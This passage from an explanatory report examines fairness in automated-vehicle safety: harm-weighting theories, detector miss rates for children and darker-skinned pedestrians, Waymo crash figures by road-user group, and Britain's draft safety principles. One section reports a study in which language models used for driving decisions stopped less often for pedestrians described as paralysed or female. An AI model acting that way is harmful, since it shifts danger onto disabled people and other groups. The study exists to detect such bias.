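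They also describe two profiles. Under "risk-averse altruism", the AV protects the person with the highest valence unless this would put its own passengers at risk of severe injury. Under "threshold egoism", it protects its passengers unless this would put someone with a higher valence at risk of severe injury. In a simulated example, an AV carrying three people can hit an oncoming car, a child on foot or a wall. Its choice depends on its speed:

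| Speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 34 mph | Hits the child | Hits the wall |
| 17 mph | Hits the wall | Hits the child |

At 34 mph every collision exceeds the threshold for severe injury, so the "altruistic" AV gives priority to its passengers. Their expected harm is 12.64 if the AV aims at the wall, 7.02 if it aims at the car and 2.46 if it aims at the child. The last figure comes entirely from an assumed 20% chance that the AV will miss the child and hit the wall or the car. The "egoistic" AV has to protect the child and hits the wall. At 17 mph the passengers could survive hitting the wall without severe injury, so the altruistic AV chooses it. The egoistic AV hits the child, because the impact is just below the threshold for severe injury.

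Under the altruistic profile, the vehicle therefore sacrifices the child in the case where the child is more likely to die. Someone who chose a profile by its name would probably expect the opposite. With a sharp threshold, a tiny change in speed can also reverse the choice. A weighted sum would still reverse the choice at some point, but only where the harms on both sides were nearly balanced.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their theory "quite clearly discriminates between different road users". They note that the German Ethics Commission's rule against distinctions by personal features would seem to exclude valences based on age, though perhaps not on whether someone is a pedestrian or a cyclist. The binding German and EU bans would presumably exclude the example ranking too. Ranking road users by mode of travel may be lawful, but it would still need a justification. One justification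 is that pedestrians are vulnerable, but the harm estimate already accounts for this, so giving them a higher valence counts it twice.

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) turn valences into weights in a later version of the theory, *Automated Driving Without Ethics*. An AV that minimises harm would choose the action with the lowest Σ *w*ᵢ*h*ᵢ, where *h*ᵢ is a person's expected harm and *w*ᵢ the weight that reflects their valence. They also propose a rule based on Rawls, which minimises the largest expected harm as long as everyone else's stays below a danger threshold, and an egalitarian rule that penalises unequal harm. In ordinary driving, the weights make the AV slow down near people with stronger claims or keep further away from them. This seems a better use of the weights than choosing victims, since the AV can give a child more room without hitting anyone else.

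The researchers suggest agreeing on the right answers to a set of standard cases, then finding weights that produce them. This would make the value judgements public, but people would first have to agree on those answers, which dilemma studies failed to get them to do. The researchers reject the idea that a vehicle can make moral decisions itself. They imagine a coffee machine that gives free coffee to young men but never to old women. The machine has no concept of age or sex, yet its behaviour is discriminatory, and its designers are responsible.

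### What simulated traffic leaves out

Computer simulations let researchers compare planners safely and cheaply by running each one through the same situations. They can show that changing a weight shifts risk from one person to another, as the theory predicts, but they provide much less evidence about how many people a planner would injure on real streets.

Researchers often judge a planner by the same risk estimates it was built to minimise. If the risk model underestimates how badly older cyclists are injured, the planner will pass them too closely and the evaluation won't show the mistake. Counting simulated crashes helps a little, because the simulation records collisions whether or not the planner predicted them, but the same model still estimates the injuries.

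The choice of scenarios also affects the results. T-junctions made up 80% of the scenarios in the collective-risk study, far more than their share of any normal journey. Its percentages therefore can't be converted into injuries per hour of cycling, which a regulator would need to apply the no-group-worse condition. Li and Okhrin assumed that the AV perceived everyone around it correctly, and they estimated the danger to pedestrians and cyclists from the paths these people had actually taken, with random error added. A real planner has to predict those paths, and its predictions may be less accurate for a child or a wheelchair user than for an adult on foot.

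Finally, people with fixed paths cannot adapt to the AV. On a real road, a driver behind might fail to stop when the AV brakes for a cyclist, or the cyclist might move into the space when the AV slows down. Over time, pedestrians might also step out more often as they learn that AVs always stop for them. Geisslinger and colleagues hope that the responsibility term would discourage this, but their simulation could not test it. To test it, researchers would need people who can change their behaviour, and enough time on the road for them to do so.

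## Testing and monitoring safety for each group

Before deployment, a company has to test whether its automated vehicles are less safe for some groups of road users, such as wheelchair users. It should not wait for collisions on public roads to find out. After deployment, it has to compare the test results with crash records.

### How late detection leads to a harder impact

Suppose an AV is travelling at 30 mph when a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. If the software takes *t* seconds to detect the pedestrian, the vehicle covers *v* × *t* metres before it starts to brake. Its speed when it reaches the pedestrian is:

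impact speed = √(*v*² − 2*a*(*d* − *vt*))

Here *v* is the initial speed (13.4 metres per second), *d* is the distance to the pedestrian, and *a* is the deceleration, about 7 metres per second squared for hard braking. If the expression under the root is negative, the vehicle stops in time.

| Delay | Distance left for braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 13.3 m | Stops half a metre short |
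| 0.75 seconds | 9.9 m | Hits the pedestrian at 14 mph |
| 1 second | 6.6 m | Hits the pedestrian at 21 mph |

An extra half-second to detect a pedestrian turns a near miss into a collision at a speed that, according to Waymo's researchers, carries a 10% risk of serious injury to the pedestrian. A planner that gives everyone's injuries the same weight can still cause more harm to one group, because it cannot protect someone the vehicle hasn't detected.

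### Skin tone and age in tests of pedestrian detectors

Researchers can look for such differences by running detection software on street photographs in which people have marked every pedestrian. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern ran the best-known early test in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019). They sorted pedestrians in an American driving dataset into lighter and darker skin tones and tested eight versions of two detectors. They scored each detector on average precision, which falls when the detector misses people or detects people who aren't there.

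The average score was 67.1% for lighter-skinned pedestrians and 55.9% for darker-skinned ones on a strict measure, which counts a detection only if the box the software draws around a person closely matches the correct one. On a looser measure, the scores were 92.0% and 91.4%. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well but located darker-skinned people less precisely. Imprecise location could still matter when planning software estimates a gap, but it is much less serious than failing to detect someone.

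The sample was also small, with 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the score for darker-skinned people could be wrong by 17 percentage points, and that confirming a true gap of five points would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. The gap remained when they excluded people who were partly hidden, so obstructed views did not explain it. When they retrained a detector to give three times as much weight to its errors on darker-skinned people, its strict score rose for both groups.

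In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from four datasets. They measured the miss rate, the share of pedestrians that a detector fails to find. An early version of the paper reported that the miss rate was 7.52 percentage points higher for darker-skinned people, and King's College London publicised the result. In the published version, the average miss rates were nearly equal, at 30.15% for lighter-skinned people and 29.71% for darker-skinned people. *No, Waymos aren't racist*, a 2026 article in The Argument, traced the change and suggests that the researchers had switched to a better image setup.

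Three of the eight detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often than darker-skinned people, by 2 to 4 points, and none showed a significant difference in the other direction. These tests therefore give little support to Peter Singer's concern about dark-skinned pedestrians, although they do not prove that every company's software is free of the problem. King's College London quoted one of the researchers as being "quite sure" that manufacturers' systems had the same biases, because manufacturers usually build on the same open-source systems. This was an inference, since manufacturers do not disclose their detection software.

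The results for children are much stronger. On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults. All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults overall, as did 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. At night, the average miss rates rose to 63.20% for children and 37.72% for adults. The detectors probably miss more children because children are smaller and take up less of the image. The data included only 591 labelled children, compared with 19,524 adults, but the gap is too large and consistent to dismiss as chance.

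Li and colleagues also found that detectors missed women more often than men at night (36.57% compared with 33.20%), and the difference was statistically significant for six of the eight detectors. The Argument suggests that this is statistical noise, because the researchers ran many tests without adjusting for how many they ran. The agreement among six detectors is also weaker confirmation than it appears, because they were all tested on the same pictures.

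Companies and regulators have to decide how to compare miss rates. Two of the detectors show why the gap alone is a poor guide:

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 points |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 points |

A rule requiring the smallest gap would lead a regulator to choose CSP, which misses nearly twice as many children. The regulator can avoid this levelling down by setting a maximum miss rate for each group.

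A vehicle's cameras take many pictures a second, so missing a person in one picture does not mean the vehicle would hit them. If the software checked ten pictures a second and each miss were independent of the others, the chance of missing an adult five times in a row, and so losing half a second, would be 0.2375⁵, or about 0.08%. For a child, it would be 0.4389⁵, or about 1.6%. The miss rate for children is less than twice the rate for adults, but a half-second delay would be about 20 times as likely.

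In practice the misses are related, because a child who is too small or too dark to detect in one image will probably be hard to detect in the next. The difference between children and adults would then be smaller than 20 to 1, but long delays would be more common for both. A test on single photographs cannot measure this, so companies need to test on video and record how far away each person is when the vehicle first detects them.

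### Body position and mobility aids

Newer tests have examined how a pedestrian's pose and hidden body parts affect detection. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors were worse at finding people seen from the side and people with their legs together. The side view is especially important because people crossing the road are usually side-on to an approaching vehicle. Hiding a person's lower body reduced detection more than hiding the head or upper body, which is a problem on streets lined with parked cars.

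The most accurate of these detectors, Cascade R-CNN, also had the smallest differences between the groups, which suggests that better software can reduce some inequalities without any trade-off. But in Li and colleagues' tests, the same type of detector missed 5.1% of adults and 26.6% of children, so a developer can't assume that improving overall accuracy will remove every gap.

Hardly anyone can run the same test for wheelchair users. According to *PMMA* (2026), which presents a new dataset of people with mobility aids, widely used driving datasets label pedestrians without recording whether they use a wheelchair, a walker or a cane. A detector could miss most wheelchair users and still score well on these datasets. This gap is easier to fix than most, since companies can label wheelchair users in existing recordings or pay some to take part in staged tests.

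### What lidar and radar can and cannot fix

Companies such as Waymo use lidar and radar as well as cameras. The Argument points out that skin colour should make no difference to lidar, or to radar, which uses radio waves. This is a good answer to the worry about skin tone, but it does not apply to Tesla, which uses only cameras. The Argument doubts that Tesla's vehicles have the problem either, because good modern detectors do not show it.

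The same answer is less convincing for children. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same scenes and recorded which objects each one found:

| Object | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% |
| Bicycle | 64.5% | 60.2% | 46.0% |
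| Car | 42.6% | 28.3% | 23.0% |

Adding lidar to the camera detector cut the share of pedestrians missed from 57.9% to 37.1%. If the two detectors' mistakes were unrelated, the pair would have missed only about 29%. Some people are evidently hard for both sensors to detect, so a second sensor protects them less than that calculation would suggest.

Many of these misses involved distant objects. Across all object types, both detectors missed 5.2% of objects within 10 metres, 19.7% between 10 and 30 metres away, and 58.3% beyond 50 metres. A vehicle that misses a distant pedestrian often has time to detect them later. These were also separate research detectors, and a company's system, which combines its sensors and tracks people over time, should do better.

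Cao and colleagues found that the camera was more often the only sensor to detect an object when the object was small, which suggests that lidar has trouble with small objects too. Lidar may therefore remove a disadvantage linked to skin colour but leave one linked to size, although Cao and colleagues did not compare children with adults.

The Argument replies that human drivers also find children harder to see, and that an AV should be judged by whether it is more likely to hit a child than the driver it replaces. That is the right test for the no-group-worse condition, but it doesn't address the view that children should be as safe as adults, or the view that companies should fix a known weakness even in a vehicle that already drives better than people do.

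### Testing whether a vehicle yields equally

A vehicle may detect two people equally well and still treat them differently, as human drivers do. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that American research has found that Black pedestrians wait about 32% longer for a driver to let them cross. They tested whether language models, which some researchers want to use for driving decisions, have learned similar biases.

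One study used 3,157 written descriptions of real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. The researchers made copies that differed only in a detail about the pedestrian, such as sex, age, religion or disability, and asked each model whether to stop. Any difference in the answers must therefore have come from that detail. This directly tests for the kind of distinction that German and EU law forbids in unavoidable collisions.

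The model Qwen-3 stopped for 92% of pedestrians whose sex was not specified, 61% of those described as female, and 10% of those described as paralysed. The other three models stopped nearly every time for most groups, but all three stopped less often for paralysed pedestrians. GPT-4o showed few significant differences, and a significant difference could be as small as half a percentage point.

These results do not show that any AV on the road discriminates in this way. Three of the four models were small, and a real vehicle never receives a sentence saying that a pedestrian is paralysed. Yoldas and colleagues also tested models that take pictures as input, and found differences according to the traits the models assigned to the pedestrians. That evidence is weaker because pictures of different people also differ in other ways.

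The method is more useful than the particular results. A developer could run the same simulated crossing thousands of times, changing only the pedestrian's appearance, and measure when the vehicle starts to brake. An inspector who cannot find a rule about disability in a neural network could use this test to check whether the network behaves as if it had one.

### Waymo's crash record by road-user group

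Waymo has driven far enough to compare its injury crashes with those of human drivers. A study of its first 56.7 million driverless miles found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists, Waymo reported. The results have changed little since:

| Data | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Motorcyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56.7 million miles | 92% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |
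| About 170 million miles | 92% fewer | 85% fewer | 81% fewer |
| About 220 million miles | 93% fewer | 84% fewer | 84% fewer |
| Latest figures | 93% fewer | 86% fewer | 82% fewer |

The comparison is with human drivers in the same areas over the same period and includes crashes that were not Waymo's fault, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). The Argument gives two reasons the figures may slightly overstate Waymo's safety advantage. Waymo mostly replaces Uber and Lyft drivers, who crash less often than the average driver, and its cars have done little motorway driving. Neither seems nearly enough to explain reductions of more than 80%.

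On these figures, Waymo easily meets the no-group-worse condition for all three groups. This is the best evidence so far that an AV company can make the roads much safer without shifting risk onto people outside its vehicles. The figures come from a few American cities, and other companies' vehicles may perform differently.

Similar percentage reductions do not mean equal risk. For the 220 million miles, Waymo also published how many crashes it had avoided: 76 with pedestrians, 48 with cyclists and 32 with motorcyclists. Combining these numbers with the percentages gives the approximate number of crashes in each group:

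| Group | Expected with human drivers | With Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 82 | 6 |
| Cyclists | 57 | 9 |
| Motorcyclists | 38 | 6 |

Waymo's cars were involved in more injury crashes with cyclists than with pedestrians, whereas human drivers would have had more with pedestrians. Comparing the two groups' risks also requires knowing how much time each spends on these streets. If pedestrians spent ten times as many hours there as cyclists (an invented figure), a cyclist's risk per hour would be about 7 times a pedestrian's with human drivers and 15 times with Waymo. Cyclists would be much safer with Waymo than with human drivers, but the relative gap between the two groups would be about twice as large.

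This apparent widening could easily be due to chance, because the numbers are so small. If the human figures are exact, six pedestrian crashes are compatible with a true reduction of 84% to 97%, and nine cyclist crashes with a reduction of 70% to 93%. Waymo's latest figures imply about eight motorcycle crashes, compared with an expected 44. One extra crash changes the reduction by about two percentage points, so the fall from 84% to 82% means very little.

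The figures also leave out much that matters for fairness. They include any crash with a reported injury, so a grazed knee counts as much as a death. They are not broken down for children or wheelchair users.

### How many miles a comparison needs

The statistical rule of three can be used to estimate how much driving such a comparison needs. If crashes of a certain kind happen at a rate of *λ* per mile, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is *e*^(−*λn*), which falls to 5% when *λn* is about 3. So after *n* miles without a crash of that kind, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*.

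If human drivers cause one such crash every 10 million miles, an AV has to drive 30 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that it crashes less often. If it has one crash, the requirement rises to about 47 million miles. An AV with half the human crash rate has only a 22% chance of completing 30 million miles without a crash, so failing this test does not show that a vehicle is dangerous.

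Safety is much harder to demonstrate for small groups. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would injure a pedestrian about once every 2.7 million miles. If one in a hundred of those pedestrians used a wheelchair (an invented figure), human drivers would injure a wheelchair user once every 270 million miles. An AV fleet would then need to drive about 810 million miles without such a crash to show that it injures wheelchair users less often. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*), so this would take nearly four years, and Waymo would change its software many times in that period.

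A dangerous vehicle could also go unnoticed. If an AV were twice as likely as a human driver to injure wheelchair users, there would still be about a one in five chance that it had injured none after 220 million miles, so a clean record over that distance could be falsely reassuring.

The result also depends on who has the burden of proof. Requiring companies to prove that no group is worse off may delay vehicles that would save lives by years, but requiring regulators to prove that a group is worse off would leave the smallest groups with hardly any protection. A reasonable compromise is to require proof from crash records for large groups, such as pedestrians and cyclists, and to rely more on staged tests for small ones. By the rule of three, 300 runs with a wheelchair dummy and no failures are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a vehicle fails less than 1% of the time in that situation.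 Test tracks are less varied than streets, so the runs need to include poor light, parked cars and unusual movements.

### Britain's draft safety principles

Britain has gone further than most countries in proposing a rule about groups. The Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on 20 May 2024, requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles for deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself. The principles must aim to make AVs at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to improve road safety in Great Britain. Both aims concern overall safety, and neither sets a limit for any group.

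In June 2025 the government asked for evidence on whether to add a principle of equality and fairness. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a summary of the 80 responses, reports that 85% of the 59 who answered this question were in favour. Many respondents wanted safety to improve for every group of road users, not only on average. Opponents argued that fairness had nothing to do with road safety, or that the UN's planned regulation already covered it.

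Eleven road user and safety organisations responded, but no disability group did. Respondents raised concerns on disabled people's behalf, for example that AVs might not recognise wheelchair users or people with guide dogs, and that companies don't test vehicles with varied enough dummies. Some also thought the proposals neglected the particular risks to motorcyclists, and doubted that AVs could deal safely with horse riders. The safety charity RoSPA's *Response to Department for Transport and Centre for Autonomous and Connected Vehicles’ consultation* supported using the Highway Code as a starting point and said the approval process should take account of the needs of diverse groups.

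In June 2026 the government published ten draft principles. None mentions equality or fairness by name, but two deal with groups. Under principle 6, as worded in the Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), AVs should improve road safety "for all", which includes "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Under principle 7, AVs should interact safely with everyone, particularly those most at risk in a collision. It lists pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people.

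German and EU law forbid a vehicle to weigh people's personal characteristics in an unavoidable collision, but the British draft does not. A British regulator could still object to a planner that valued older people's lives less, since this would increase the risk to that group, but the regulator would have to argue that the increase was disproportionate.

### Whether principle 6 can conflict with itself

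Under Principle 6, a vehicle also "should seek to minimise the potential for harm" when risks occur. This can conflict with the protection for groups. In the earlier example of three policies for programming AVs, policy B led to the fewest deaths but raised the death rate for cyclists from 12 to 13. Minimising harm favours B, but the ban on disproportionate increases may exclude it.

Whether the principle excludes B depends on what "disproportionate" means. One could argue that any increase in risk for cyclists is disproportionate when car occupants become ten times safer, or that five additional cyclist deaths are proportionate to a policy that saves 195 lives overall. The consultation paper supports the stricter reading, because it says that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group. But the principle is worded more loosely, and a company could reasonably rely on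 that wording.

The two instructions can also conflict in emergencies. In Goodall's helmet case, minimising harm shifts risk onto riders who wear helmets. The draft does not specify whether helmeted riders count as a "group of road users" or how finely regulators should divide people into groups.

The government could remove most of the conflict by ranking the protection for groups above the instruction to minimise harm, in line with Koopman and Widen's approach. Companies and the public would then at least know which took priority.

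Another solution is to read "minimise the potential for harm" as an instruction to reduce the danger to each person as far as possible, without adding up everyone's injuries. This works for hard braking and lower speeds, which help nearly everyone, but it doesn't determine what a vehicle should do when protecting one person endangers another.

### Why the government refused a numerical target

In its consultation paper, the Department for Transport rejected suggestions for a target such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. No company yet has a large driverless fleet in Britain, so trials there will not produce enough data for some time to show with statistical reliability whether vehicles meet such a target. The department also pointed out that safety varies between types of road, that some police forces have had problems with their collision records, and that nobody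 can count a vehicle's crashes before it is allowed on the road.

These are good reasons not to make a crash target a condition of approval, but weaker reasons for having no crash figures after approval. The transport secretary must publish an annual report on the AV fleet's performance, and many respondents wanted crash figures broken down by road-user group. Some also wanted details of the people involved, such as age and disability, and some wanted independent checks on companies' data.

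A regulator could use such figures to decide when to investigate, without treating them as proof. Suppose human drivers would injure five motorcyclists over the distance that AVs drive in a year. If AVs were equally safe, they would injure ten or more in only about 3% of years, so ten would be a sensible trigger for an investigation. But a fleet twice as dangerous would have only about a 54% chance of reaching that trigger in a given year. Using two years of data and a trigger of 16 would raise the chance of detecting such a fleet to about 84%, but another year of injuries would occur first.

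Near misses could give an earlier warning than injuries because they are far more common. Many respondents to the Department for Transport wanted companies to report them, for example when a vehicle brakes suddenly for a motorcyclist. Several companies objected that near misses were not a useful or practical measure, and another respondent pointed out that there are usually no comparable figures for human drivers. Without such figures, near misses are a poor way to show that AVs are safer than people, but a regulator could still use them to compare one software version with the next, or to check whether vehicles brake later for some groups than for others.

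The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS. Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect, and the government expects the wider rules for AVs in place in the second half of 2027. Ministers therefore still have time to define "disproportionate" and specify which groups the annual report will cover.

### What the UN regulation requires

The UN regulation of June 2026 sets an overall safety standard, and Britain wants to align its rules with it. According to the Department for Transport, manufacturers must have a safety management system, monitor their vehicles in service and report on how they perform. They must also present a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. The department's description includes no separate safety limit for cyclists, children or any other group.

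Some respondents to the British call for evidence said these requirements were sufficient, because the manufacturer's argument should show that AVs benefit other road users. The manufacturer could show this with results for each group, but not with only a total.

Several manufacturers and trade bodies oppose additional national requirements, arguing that these would duplicate work and delay deployment. That is a fair objection to a second set of tests, but a weak objection to reporting results for each group from data that companies already have to collect. Recording whether an injured person was walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle adds almost nothing to the cost of investigating a crash. Recording a disability is more intrusive, and a regulator would need the injured person's consent or another lawful way to obtain the information.
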